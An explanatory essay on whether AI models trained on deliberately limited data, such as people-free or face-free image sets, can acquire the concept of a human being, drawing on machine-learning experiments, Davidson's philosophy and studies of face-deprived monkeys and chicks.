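# Can an AI trained on deliberately limited data learn what a human being is?

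## What it means for a model to have the concept of a human being

The artificial intelligence systems now in wide use learn from examples. Developers feed a program a large collection of text, pictures or both, called the *training data*, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The program with its adjusted numbers is the *model*. Nobody writes a definition of a dog or a person into the model, so whatever it can do with either comes from the examples. Ordinary training data is full of people, because people write the text and take the photographs, which mostly show other people.

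Researchers and companies have removed people from image sets, a school subject from a body of text, or everything written after a certain year. Such a *limited dataset* leaves a *gap*, something in the world that the data does not show, or hardly shows. For example, a model might learn from a million photographs of mountains, dogs, kitchens and lorries, with no human being in any of them, and then be given a photograph of a woman waiting at a bus stop. It might label the bus stop and ignore the woman. It might match her to the most similar thing in its training data, perhaps some other upright animal. Or it might group her photograph with other photographs of people, and so recognise people as a kind without having a name for them. Asking only whether the model knows what a human being is would not distinguish between these outcomes.

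### How a model learns, and how to look inside it

Training normally runs in stages. The first and largest is *pretraining*, in which the model learns general patterns from a large dataset. A language model does this by predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a large body of text. An image model may do it without labels, by learning that two crops of one photograph belong together. *Fine-tuning* is further training, after pretraining, on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as answering questions or detecting pedestrians. A model pretrained on data without people may still be shown thousands of them in fine-tuning, and a test after that measures the effect of both stages.

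A model turns every input into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, called the input's *representation*. Training tends to give similar inputs similar lists. A common measure of similarity treats two lists a and b as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|). It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Which inputs count as similar depends heavily on the data. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, compared the similarity between photographs with the similarity between their captions. Two city scenes, one with red buses and one with a spire at night, had an image similarity of 0.96 but a caption similarity of 0.44. Two pictures of small birds on branches had an image similarity of −0.06 but a caption similarity of 0.97. Differences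 above 0.4 were uncommon, occurring in about 2% of pairs.

Nobody can interpret such a list by eye, so researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier that they train on the representations without changing the model. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the list h by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "person" if the total, w·h + b, is above zero. If a classifier this simple can separate photographs with people from photographs without them, the representation already contained the information. This doesn't show that the model uses that information. The probe also learned from labelled examples of people that the researchers supplied.

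### Five abilities

In experiments, a *concept* can be defined as what lets a system recognise a kind of thing, tell its members apart, produce or describe it, and draw correct conclusions about it. For human beings, this requires five abilities, each of which needs its own test.

- Recognising people: the system separates a person from a statue, a chimpanzee and a coat on a hanger.
- Telling individuals apart: it matches two photographs of one woman taken thirty years apart, and does not match her with her sister.
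- Depicting or describing people: it draws a body with the usual parts in the usual places, or writes a description that a reader would accept as one of a person.
- Inferring what people need, believe and can suffer: if a man left the room before his brother moved the keys, he will look for them in the old place.
- Counting all people as people: the other abilities hold up for an infant, for someone in a wheelchair, and for people whose clothes, skin colour or language seldom occur in the data.

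Inference is perhaps the hardest of these to test, because a model can reproduce the sentence "people need water" from memory. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) offers a way to distinguish inference from recall. Its experiments train language models on facts about invented things with made-up names. These things fall into categories based on shared properties, but the text never states the categories. The experiments then test whether a model extends a property from one member of a category to the others. The models did so far more for members of the same category than for outsiders, although they recalled facts from training better still. When the shared properties were removed from the training text, the difference between members and outsiders disappeared. The categories were artificial, so the result should be applied to people with caution. But it suggests how a model could store many sentences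 about individual persons and have no basis for concluding that what hurts one of them will hurt the next.

A model does not need to care about people to have the concept of a human being. A swindler needs to understand very well what his victims believe and fear, but his understanding does not benefit them. A model can likewise have the concept without behaving in ways that favour the people it recognises. It can also have ingredients of the concept, such as the information that a probe detects, without having the concept itself.

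An example from Gideoni and colleagues shows how a system can pass one test and fail another. An image network can recognise a zebra, and a language model can write about zebras. An engineer joins them with an *adapter*, a small connection that turns image representations into input for the language model. The adapter is trained on captioned photographs that include no zebras, and both networks keep their original abilities. Can the combined system name a zebra in a photograph?

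Captioning models mostly cannot name a concept that was withheld from their training data. The experiments withheld everyday concepts such as pizza, umbrellas and toothbrushes. A small model named the withheld concept in 1.2% of cases, compared with 84.0% for the same design trained on the full data. For a model with seven billion parameters, the figures were 21.5% and 87.3%. The larger model described a pizza as a large round pie with a crust and called an umbrella a kite, but it named a toothbrush correctly. The scoring looked for the right word, so the pie counted as a failure, which seems a little harsh. A test of the image half alone would suggest that the system recognises pizza, even though its captions suggest otherwise.

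### How much has to be right

Philosophers distrusted single tests of this sort long before there were models to test. In a 1982 essay reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), the American philosopher Donald Davidson discusses a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up an oak tree. An onlooker says that the dog thinks the cat went up that tree. Davidson asks whether the dog can believe that anything is a tree. This would seem to require many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He holds that there is no fixed list of required beliefs, but that without a good number of them there is no reason to call a belief a belief about trees.

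Richard Rorty, another American philosopher, illustrated Davidson's view in the *Boston Globe* in October 2003 with the example of someone who is sure that beavers are white, live in the desert and weigh 300 pounds. On this view, the person has no beliefs about beavers at all, not even mistaken ones, and his word "beaver" stands for something else, if it stands for anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that an interpreter cannot work out what a speaker's words mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or discover the beliefs without knowing what the words mean. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs, at least the simplest ones, are largely true, and assigns meanings accordingly. If nearly everything a man says about "beavers" comes out false, the interpreter has probably picked the wrong animal.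 On this view, mistakes are possible only against a background of true beliefs, so a man can be wrong about how much beavers weigh only if he is right about other things, such as that they build dams.

Suppose a driving system's training data shows people only as upright shapes that start to move when a light changes. The system may flag such shapes at a crossing very reliably, and its designers, who do have the concept of a person, may have named that output "person". But nothing in the system connects the shape with thirst, with having a name, or with a baby asleep in the back seat. By Davidson's standard, crediting this system with even a partly mistaken idea of human beings would be generous.

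The view has serious opponents. In *Rorty on Davidson and Descartes*, Brian Weatherson (2003) praised Rorty's article for its clarity but called the view false, deferring to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest LePore for the reasons. Both reject *holism*, the doctrine that beliefs and meanings get their content only from their place in a larger whole. Michael Dummett objected that holism leaves learning unexplained, because people learn a language piece by piece and holism seems to require them to understand all of it at once. His objection applies to some extent to machines too. In *Latent Taxonomies*, recall and inference both rose during training while the gap between them widened, which looks more like gradual growth than like a network of beliefs appearing all at once.

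Davidson also requires more than any test of a model could establish. He held that only a creature with language can have thoughts, although Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads him as claiming only that nobody could ever confirm thought in a creature without language. He also warned that we can be justified in attributing a desire to a machine and still be wrong. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles, for example, may find no better explanation of a missile's path than that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. If we define a concept as a set of abilities, we don't have to settle whether a model believes anything. Davidson's argument still bears on how we judge whether a model has the concept. A hundred correct answers about upright shapes at crossings are weaker evidence than a dozen spread over bodies, names, needs and beliefs.

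### Five ways to limit data

Researchers can limit a dataset by amount, subject, date, type of input, or the groups of people who appear in it. A limit on amount might give a model no more words than a child hears. A limit on subject removes one topic, such as people, and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. A date limit leaves plenty of data about people, but if the cutoff is 1930, none of it describes people who have seen the moon landing.

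Training a model on text alone or images alone changes how its concepts relate to one another as well as how much detail they carry. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with 15,455 analogies of the form "king is to queen as man is to woman", built from 746 concepts. For example, they took the representation of "queen", subtracted "king", added "man" and checked whether the result was close to "woman". The right answer was among the ten nearest candidates more than 75% of the time for every text model, but less than 45% of the time for every image model. This is probably because photographs are rather poor at conveying abstract ideas and nouns such as the names of countries.

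Collectors usually leave groups of people out of training data through neglect. A collector who gathers photographs from a website gets the places and people that its users photograph, and few collectors check who is missing.

Developers and researchers usually limit training data for four reasons: privacy, copyright, safety and scientific experiment. In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) built an image set without people, mainly because of privacy and copyright. Getting consent from everyone who appears in web photographs is close to impossible, and not all such photographs carry a licence for reuse. European and British data-protection law may allow research on personal data, but generally only on as much as the research requires. For safety, a developer may want a model that cannot produce sexual images or instructions for a poison, and some writers would keep an AI ignorant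 of people altogether. In experiments, scientists remove one part of a model's training data to see which abilities it loses.

### What a fair comparison needs

Removing a subject from training data always removes other things too. Asano and colleagues used automatic face and body detectors to filter people out of a set of about ten million photographs, which left some six million. The discarded photographs presumably included a good share of the kitchens, beaches and football pitches. If a model trained on the rest does badly at some task, the cause may be the missing people, the missing kitchens or the smaller number of photographs. Researchers therefore train a *matched control*, a second model with the same design, training procedure and amount of data, but with people left in. This rules out the number of photographs as the cause, but the missing kitchens are harder to rule out because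 the control's data still includes them.

*Leakage* causes the opposite error, in which a model appears to have worked out unaided what it was in fact given. Some leakage occurs because filters miss material they should remove. Paid annotators flagged around 2% of the photographs that had passed the detectors, roughly 28,000 in a collection of 1.4 million, though not all of these showed people because the annotators also looked for number plates, signatures and offensive content. Other leakage comes through hints, such as a glove on a bench or the sentence "the driver waved". A model can also get information about a withheld subject from a component that somebody else trained earlier. Gideoni and colleagues avoided CLIP, a popular image network, in their larger experiment because it had already been trained on pictures paired with words.

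Researchers can remove a concept from training data almost completely when they generate the data themselves. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta and Oxford, used computer-rendered scenes of simple coloured objects. The researchers trained models both to answer questions about scenes and to draw them, and could remove a concept such as "yellow" or "sphere" from the training examples for one task while keeping it in those for the other. A text filter removed every mention of the concept. For all concepts except spatial relations, the researchers could also check the rendering program's own records, which street photographs don't have. They compared each model with two others trained with the same amount of data and computing: a matched control trained on the concept in both tasks, and a model trained on it in neither, which gave the score to expect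 without any exposure.

Recognising a concept and depicting it were largely separate abilities. Models that had learned to answer questions about a colour or shape drew it no better than models that had never been trained on it, and learning to draw it did not help models answer questions about it. For size, number and position, learning to answer questions partly carried over to drawing. Learning to draw helped only with questions about number, and only slightly. An AI model judged the drawings, 100 for each concept, and the researchers used a single random seed, so the small differences are weak evidence.

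Models that had learned to draw a colour or shape, but failed to answer questions about it, later learned to answer them much faster than models with no exposure to it. The researchers fine-tuned both groups for 2,000 steps on data that included the missing concept and measured progress every 200 steps. The first group's accuracy averaged 0.13 to 0.27 higher over the run. *Relearning cost*, the amount of data a model needs to acquire a withheld skill compared with training from scratch, can therefore detect parts of a concept in a model that fails every direct test of it.

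## Image recognisers trained without pictures of people

Deleting people from photographs is harder than deleting a colour from computer-drawn scenes, because people appear in the background of pictures of almost everything else. Asano and colleagues attempted it with PASS, a dataset about the size of ImageNet, the collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs on which computer-vision researchers had long pretrained their models.

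The researchers started from 100 million photographs posted on the website Flickr. About 17 million carried a licence that lets anyone reuse a picture if they credit its maker. Some seven million of those were broken files or pictures of a single flat colour, and the rest went through the face and body detectors. The face detector rejected a photograph at a confidence of only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the body detector needed 0.5. A few Flickr users had posted far more than everyone else, so the researchers took at most 80 photographs from each user. Paid annotators spent three weeks checking the resulting sample, and most of the things they flagged were number plates.

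The final PASS set has 1,440,191 photographs. The researchers checked 2,000 of the annotators' decisions and found two minor misses. At that rate, about 1,400 photographs in the set would still show something the annotators should have caught. Two misses are too few for a firm estimate, but leakage on this scale is unlikely to explain much.

### Learning without labels

PASS has no labels, so a network has to learn from it by *self-supervised learning*, which derives the training task from the pictures themselves. Asano and colleagues mostly used a method called MoCo-v2.

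1. A program makes two altered copies of one photograph. It crops each at random, sometimes keeping as little as a fifth of the picture, and may flip it, blur it or shift its colours.
2. The network turns one copy into a representation, q. A second network, whose numbers are a slowly updated average of the first network's, turns the other copy into a representation k⁺.
3. The program compares q with k⁺ and with the representations of many other photographs. All the lists have length 1, so the product q·k is the cosine similarity. The error is −log [exp(q·k⁺/τ) / Σ exp(q·k/τ)], where the sum covers k⁺ and all the others, and the constant τ sets how heavily close rivals count.
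4. The error is small when q is close to its partner and far from everything else. The training procedure adjusts the first network to reduce it, and goes through the whole collection 200 times.

Two crops of a bicycle photo may share only a bit of wheel. To match them without being given the label "bicycle", the network has to encode which shapes and textures tend to occur together, and ignore lighting and position. If the data included people, one crop might show a face and the other a hand, and the network would learn to associate the two. PASS contains no pictures of people, so a network trained on it sees no such pairs.

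### Tests on people

A network pretrained this way outputs only representations, so to test it on people, the researchers added layers and fine-tuned the whole system on COCO, a set of everyday photographs in which annotators had outlined 80 kinds of object, including people. Object detection is usually scored by *average precision*, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box reaches a threshold, and the score is an average over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%.

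A harder test, *dense pose*, required the system to match points on a person's body in a photograph to points on a three-dimensional model of the body's surface. The table gives both scores for four networks that differ only in their pretraining photographs. Places is a collection of scenes with people left in. The last column shows results from a test with few labelled examples.

| Pretraining photographs | Finding people | Dense pose | Pascal VOC, 16 examples per category |
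|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55.5 | 65.0 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet with people removed | 55.4 | 64.8 | 73.8 |
| Places | 55.9 | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| PASS | 55.5 | 64.9 | 70.3 |

PASS did as well as ImageNet on people, even though it contains no pictures of them, and fell slightly behind, by 0.7 points, across all 80 kinds of object. Pretraining clearly mattered, since a network that started from random numbers scored 26.4 across all objects, against 38.0 for PASS, and did not learn dense pose at all. The researchers could run each pretraining only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

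ImageNet's pictures differ from those in PASS in many ways besides the presence of people, so the researchers built a matched control by repeating their procedure without the filter for people. In the resulting set, 57% of the photographs contained people. Twelve of thirteen measures changed by less than two points, and the score for finding people rose from 55.5 to 55.6. Scores on flowers and dried plants mostly fell a little, presumably because people had replaced some of the plants.

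### Where the network lagged

Pascal VOC is another set of everyday photographs, with 20 categories, one of which is "person". Here the researchers trained only a probe for each category, on 16 labelled examples, without fine-tuning the models. The model trained on PASS scored 70.3 and the one trained on ImageNet scored 76.1, a much wider gap than any after fine-tuning.

Most of the gap seems to have a cause other than the missing people. Removing people from ImageNet lowered its score by only 2.3 points, and it also made the dataset smaller. Places, which includes people, did worse than PASS. In a version of the test with four labelled examples per category, PASS scored 57.6. Putting people back raised this to 59.8, while choosing people-free Flickr photographs that resembled ImageNet's categories raised it more, to 61.6. Pretraining a different kind of network on PASS with a newer method,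 DINO, gave 64.3.

ImageNet consists largely of tidy pictures of single objects, many of the same kinds as in Pascal VOC, and this probably accounts for most of its lead. The absence of people may account for a couple of points. The published scores are averages over all 20 categories, so we can't tell from them whether the network trained without people lost those points on people or on other categories.

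### What the labelled people taught

Before the dense-pose test, the PASS network was fine-tuned on data containing 99,000 people, with annotations of their bodies. The experiment therefore shows that a network pretrained without pictures of people can later learn about them as well as other networks do. It doesn't show that the network got the concept of a person from its pretraining images, and Asano and colleagues don't claim that it did. They write that PASS cannot be used to learn models of people, and give pose recognition as an example.

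A smaller experiment gives a clearer picture of what pretraining contributed, because earlier work had found that with all of COCO's labels, pretraining gave almost no advantage on this task. The researchers fine-tuned networks to find points such as elbows and knees, using only 1,000 photographs with about 2,000 labelled people. The network pretrained on PASS scored 40.0 and a randomly initialised one 25.9. Pretraining on PASS, which contains no people, therefore helped the network learn to find these points from few examples. It is less clear how much more pictures of people in pretraining would have helped. The only other network in the comparison, which scored 39.7, had learned from ImageNet's labels, so it differed from the PASS network in its training method as well as its pictures.

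The abilities that carried over are probably quite general. Finding an elbow requires separating a figure from the chair behind it, following an outline and noticing where a sleeve bends. A model can learn all of this from photographs without people. Such photographs still contain coats, chairs and staircases made to fit human bodies, and animals with heads, legs and joints. Asano and colleagues did not remove the coats and chairs as well, so their results don't show how much these helped.

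A model can infer more from traces of people if its training data also included pictures of people. *NOBODY Was There* (2026) studies captioning models that sometimes mention a person when none is visible in the photograph. To correct this, the study had models caption 29,569 photographs without a visible person and built training examples from the results. A captioning model can connect an unmade bed with a sleeper because its training data contained both, whereas a network pretrained on PASS has been shown beds without sleepers.

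The network may have already grouped people together before the labels named that group. If so, photographs of people should fall close together in its representations before it receives any labelled examples of people. Asano and colleagues tested how well representations sorted into groups without labels, but they scored the groups on objects, scenes and flowers and reported no result for people. Even a clear success with people would establish only the first of the five abilities that make up the concept. None of the tests required the network to tell one woman from another or to work out what either of them needs.

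There is also some evidence that the networks learn what bodies look like mainly from the labelled photographs used in fine-tuning. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) trained dense-pose systems on labelled COCO photographs with only the faces hidden. Covering each face with a black square lowered the score by 2.5 points, from 63.5 to 61.0, whereas pretraining on PASS instead of ImageNet had lowered it by 0.1 in the earlier experiment. The comparison is rough, since the two experiments used different pose methods and the faces may have been missing from pretraining in the later one too.

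### Erasing people and keeping the kitchen

Zhong, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human Action Recognition Representations Without Real Humans*, erased people from video but kept the surroundings, such as kitchens. They took 150,000 YouTube clips of 150 human actions and used one program to outline the people in each frame and another to fill in a plausible background. The erasure worked in most clips, and it may leave a smudge that moves as the person moved.

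The network first learned without labels by predicting the covered parts of video frames. The researchers then fine-tuned it on six sets of action videos, including competitive diving, furniture assembly and drone footage. Its average accuracy was 58.0%, compared with 59.9% for a network pretrained on the original clips. When the researchers used a probe, which leaves the pretrained network unchanged, the scores were 28.4% and 28.7%. Both scores were low, so their similarity is only weak evidence that the two kinds of pretraining work equally well.

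Removing people made little difference while the network was learning general visual patterns, but the difference grew when the researchers added a second stage of pretraining in which each clip was labelled with its action. With a probe, accuracy was 42.4% without people and 48.4% with them. After fine-tuning, it was 65.6% and 68.1%. This is probably because a network shown an empty pool labelled "diving" can only learn about pools, whereas one that sees the diver can also learn how the body moves.

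Adding computer-animated people to the labelled stage nearly closed the gap, at 47.9% and 67.0%. This solves the privacy problem because the animated figures aren't real people. It is a less interesting test of whether a network can do without images of people, because the training data again included human figures.

### Larger models

The PASS result dates from 2021, and image models have since grown much larger. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a model from scratch on 2.1 billion captioned pictures with black squares over the faces. It correctly named the objects in 64.4% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 64.8% for a model that had seen the faces. This suggests that hiding faces barely reduces a large model's accuracy on ordinary objects. But the bodies remained in view and the captions could still mention people, so the model could still learn a good deal about them.

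Khirodkar, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment in *Sapiens2*, pretraining networks without labels on a billion photographs that each showed at least one prominent person. They then kept each network unchanged and trained a small add-on to find points on the body. Their largest network, with five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), scored 74.7, while DINOv3, a general-purpose network with nearly seven billion, scored 68.2. Among networks of around one billion parameters, the Sapiens2 network led by less than a point, 68.3 to 67.6, although it was the larger of the two.

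Training on pictures of people did not guarantee success either. An earlier network in the same series, with 1.2 billion parameters, learned only by filling in hidden patches in 300 million pictures of people. It scored 58.2, while a general-purpose network less than a third its size scored 63.8. Khirodkar and colleagues attribute the weakness to the training method, which preserves fine detail but does little to group pictures by what they show.

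These comparisons are between networks trained only on images of people and general-purpose networks trained on mixed images, which also included people. The main PASS networks were also very small by current standards, with roughly 25 million parameters. The largest Sapiens2 network's lead may mean that larger networks benefit more from seeing people in pretraining, but its training method also differed from DINOv3's. Testing this would require a people-free image collection hundreds of times the size of PASS and a matched control collection that includes people.

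## Networks and monkeys raised without faces

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, tested whether networks trained on photographs without faces could tell one person from another, a question the work on PASS had left open. They wanted to know whether people recognise faces because of something inborn or because they see so many of them. Researchers can't raise a child without letting it see faces, but they can remove faces from a network's training data.

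Xu and colleagues mainly used AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012. Its five *convolutional layers* slide small filters across a picture and record how strongly each filter's pattern occurs at each position. Three more layers turn these records into a category. The researchers started with the 1,281,167 training photographs in ImageNet. They ran a face detector on the photographs, and then two people separately looked for the faces of humans or other primates, cartoon faces and objects made to look human. The researchers discarded a photograph if either person found any of these, and then discarded every category with fewer than 640 photographs left. This left 662,619 photographs in 736 of the original 1,000 categories. A network trained on them named the right category on its first guess 57.3% of the time. That is about as accurate as an ordinary AlexNet, which has more categories to choose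 from.

### Detecting faces and naming people

The network had no output for faces, so the researchers replaced its last three layers with a new classifier. To test whether the network could tell faces from objects, they trained this classifier on 70 photographs of faces and 70 of each of 204 other categories. To test whether it could tell individuals apart, they trained another classifier on 250 photographs of each of 133 people and tested it on 50 new photographs of each person. They did the same with an ordinary AlexNet, and repeated both tests with ResNet-18, a deeper design that recognises objects more accurately.

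| Network | Faces labelled as faces | Individuals named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet trained without faces | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| Ordinary AlexNet | 93.9% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-18 trained without faces | 92.9% | 65.3% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 59.8% |

The networks trained without faces missed a few more faces than the ordinary ones but were slightly better at identifying whose face it was. Random guessing would score below 1% on either task.

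These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the classifiers did much of the learning. The classifier for identifying individuals learned from 33,250 labelled photographs of faces. Its first layer has about 177 million adjustable weights (43,264 inputs times 4,096 outputs), far more than a simple probe or the five convolutional layers beneath it. A classifier this large can learn a good deal about 133 people by itself. Xu and colleagues don't report fitting the same classifier to an untrained network, which would have shown how much it learned without the network's training.

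Xu and colleagues had no matched control either. The ordinary networks were ready-made and had trained on nearly twice as many photographs, from all 1,000 categories. The smaller training set may explain some of the missed faces, but it is less likely to explain the better scores on individuals, since less data normally makes a network worse. Unlike PASS, their data also included photographs of people whose faces were out of view, so the face-deprived networks could still learn from necks, shoulders and hands.

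### Faces represented as objects

Each filter in AlexNet's fifth layer produces one *channel*, and Xu and colleagues called a channel face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to any other category. Two of the 256 channels were face-selective in the network trained without faces, and four were in the ordinary network. Xu and colleagues measured a channel's selectivity by dividing its average response to faces by its average response to the category that produced the next strongest response. This ratio averaged 1.29 in the network trained without faces and 3.63 in the ordinary one.

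They also calculated S = (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n), where rᵢ is a channel's response to category i and n is the number of categories. S is 1 for a channel that responds equally to every category and 1/n for a channel that responds to only one. S averaged 0.71 without faces in training and 0.25 with them. Five more networks trained without faces each developed one or two weakly selective channels, so the first result was not due to chance.

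Xu and colleagues suggest that these channels reuse features the network learned from other objects. Work on the brain offers some support for this. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* examined neurons that prefer faces and also respond to objects that look like faces. Their responses depended more on single features, such as dark holes or a round shape, than on a face-like arrangement. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes models trained to predict activity in the brain's face and body areas. Models trained without pictures of faces or bodies still mostly came to prefer the right category. But the activity they learned to predict came from brains that had experience of faces and bodies, so information about these categories could have leaked into the models.

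The researchers then compared faces with bowling pins, a category absent from both AlexNets' training data. Compared with the ordinary network, the network trained without faces had representations of different faces that were less similar to one another and more similar to those of bowling pins.

This looser grouping could explain both differences between the AlexNets in the table. Faces are easier to mistake for objects when they lie close to them, and easier to tell apart when they lie far from one another. The distance between two representations of length 1 with cosine similarity s is √(2 − 2s). For invented similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, the distances are 0.45 and 0.63, so a classifier has more room to draw a boundary between the second pair. The explanation is incomplete because two photographs of the same woman may also have moved apart, which Xu and colleagues did not measure separately.

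The kind of training may matter too. ImageNet labels a photograph of a man holding a fish with the name of the fish, so an ordinary network scores best by ignoring who the man is. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026) cites a similar finding that people get better at recognising faces of another age group when they have to identify individuals, but not from just seeing the faces.

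### Upside-down faces

People are much worse at recognising a face when it is upside down. Psychologists call this the *inversion effect*, and many take it as a sign that people perceive an upright face as a whole, by the arrangement of its parts. In ordinary AlexNet, the two most face-selective channels responded more strongly to 20 upright faces than to the same faces upside down. The network trained without faces showed no reliable difference. Xu and colleagues measured only how strongly the channels responded, so it is unclear whether inverting photographs would have made either network worse at naming people.

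Guy and colleagues did test recognition. They trained 1,224 networks on photographs of white adults, varying the number of people from 2 to 1,000 and the number of photographs of each from 1 to 300. They then tested whether the networks could tell if two photographs showed the same person, using people who were not in the training set. The networks received no further training, so this was a cleaner test of what they had learned than one that adds a large new classifier. As the training set grew, accuracy rose steeply for upright faces but plateaued at a low level for upside-down ones.

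The networks' advantage on adults over infants also grew with training. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the gap was 0.016 for networks trained on fewer than ten photographs and 0.191 for those trained on between 10,000 and 100,000. More experience of one kind of person thus widened the gap, mainly because recognition of adults improved much faster. Experience seems to work similarly in people. Guy and colleagues mention a man born with his head upside down who recognises upside-down faces better than upright ones.

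### Networks before training

Xu and colleagues reasoned that networks, unlike brains, start without any predisposition towards faces. Baek, Song and colleagues found signs of such a predisposition, which they described in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021). They filled AlexNet's filters with random numbers and showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. The fifth layer has 43,264 *units*, one for each filter at each position, and about 250 of them responded more strongly to faces than to the other pictures. Turning the faces upside down weakened the response. A small classifier trained on these units' responses to a few dozen pictures could detect new faces.

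The likely explanation is that a face has a simple layout. Among thousands of random combinations of filters, a few will happen to match a pale oval with dark spots. Baek and colleagues also found units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Categories had more such units when the network represented their members as similar to one another and distinct from everything else.

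A convolutional network has built-in structure even when its weights are random. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) point out in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* that it processes small neighbourhoods of an image before larger ones and applies the same filters everywhere, which is enough to make it sensitive to edges. They used transformers, which lack these features, and found no sensitivity to edges or shapes before training. Sensitivity to both developed after training on simulated *retinal waves*, the bursts of activity that sweep across an animal's retina before birth or hatching. They did not test faces, so whether a preference for faces would develop in the same way is an open question.

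Baek and colleagues also trained AlexNet on three sets of photographs. After training on 500 ImageNet categories without recognisable faces, face selectivity and accuracy at detecting faces were both lower than in the untrained network. Both were higher after training on ImageNet with extra pictures of faces, though these came from the study's own collection, which may have made the test easier. Selectivity also fell after training on ordinary ImageNet, which does contain faces, and the effect was at least as large (0.82, against 0.68 for the set without faces). Learning to name other things may therefore weaken face selectivity whether or not faces appear in the photographs.

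If so, the network that Xu and colleagues trained without faces could have started with a slight preference for upright faces and lost it while learning about objects. This is uncertain because Baek and colleagues measured single units, while Xu and colleagues measured whole channels.

### Monkeys and masked keepers

Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, raised infant macaques for 6 to 24 months without letting them see a face. When he tested them with photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces and could tell individual faces of both species apart. For the next month, each monkey saw faces of only one species. Afterwards the monkeys could tell faces of that species apart but had great difficulty with the other.

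Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) came to a different conclusion in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, a study of three macaques raised without seeing faces. Staff in welders' masks raised them by hand, played with them several times a day and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered surrogates. The monkeys could hear and smell other monkeys beyond a curtain but could not see them. By about 200 days of age, ordinary macaques have *face patches*, regions of the brain that respond more to faces than to objects. The face-deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent face responses or none. Regions for hands, bodies and scenes still formed in roughly the usual places. The hand-selective area averaged 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in ordinary monkeys.

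When shown 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands, four ordinary monkeys looked more at the faces, while the three face-deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues think the face-deprived monkeys had learned that hands were the most important things around them, which makes sense because they could see their keepers' hands but not their faces.

The two experiments are hard to reconcile. Arcaro and colleagues note that, in Sugita's data, the face-deprived monkeys' preference for faces and their ability to tell faces apart were not statistically significant. The review *Face processing in animal models* nevertheless treats Sugita's result as evidence for a rough inborn template that experience refines. A defender of inborn face patches could also argue that the three monkeys were born with them and lost them through disuse. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody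 has found face patches in newborns, and that a predisposition that disappears without experience is difficult to distinguish from learning. The group was small, and the monkeys saw some faces during tests, which took at most two hours a week and included faces for only a small part of that time.

Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, propose that experience acts on an inborn map of the visual field. The part of the map for the centre of vision tends to respond more to small, curved shapes. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly activate this part, and it gradually specialises in them. Even after the deprived monkeys began seeing faces, their face regions never became as strong as those of ordinary monkeys. Networks pretrained on PASS, however, caught up on tasks involving people once they were fine-tuned on labelled examples. Monkeys may therefore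 have a sensitive period for learning about faces that these networks lack, although the monkeys' later experience also differed from fine-tuning on thousands of labelled pictures.

After the experiment, the three monkeys joined groups of other young monkeys and fitted in normally. Their lack of normal face patches evidently didn't prevent this. The monkeys had grown up with voices, smells, moving bodies and daily play, whereas the networks trained without faces had only still photographs, some of which showed bodies.

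### Chicks with one object to look at

Researchers can control a chick's experience more strictly than a monkey's. As *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains, chicks can walk on their first day and need no parental care. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers hatched chicks in darkness and kept each one alone for two weeks in a chamber with screens for walls. At first the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth. Chicks *imprint*, which means they become attached to something they see soon after hatching, normally their mother, and stay near it. In the test, one screen showed the familiar object from new angles and another showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. A chick that recognised its object would spend more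 time near it.

The chicks succeeded even though they had seen the object through only 60 degrees of rotation. Matching colours or outlines would not have been enough. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) notes that turning one of these objects can change its image more than replacing it with the other object does.

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* compared the behaviour of 35 chicks with that of networks trained on similarly limited views. The networks also recognised the object in new views. Some of them learned without labels by using the timing of the images, because views that follow one another closely usually show the same thing. This weakens the common claim that networks need thousands or millions of labelled pictures to learn what a chick learns from one object. The chick also learns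 from more than one picture, since it watches its object for days.

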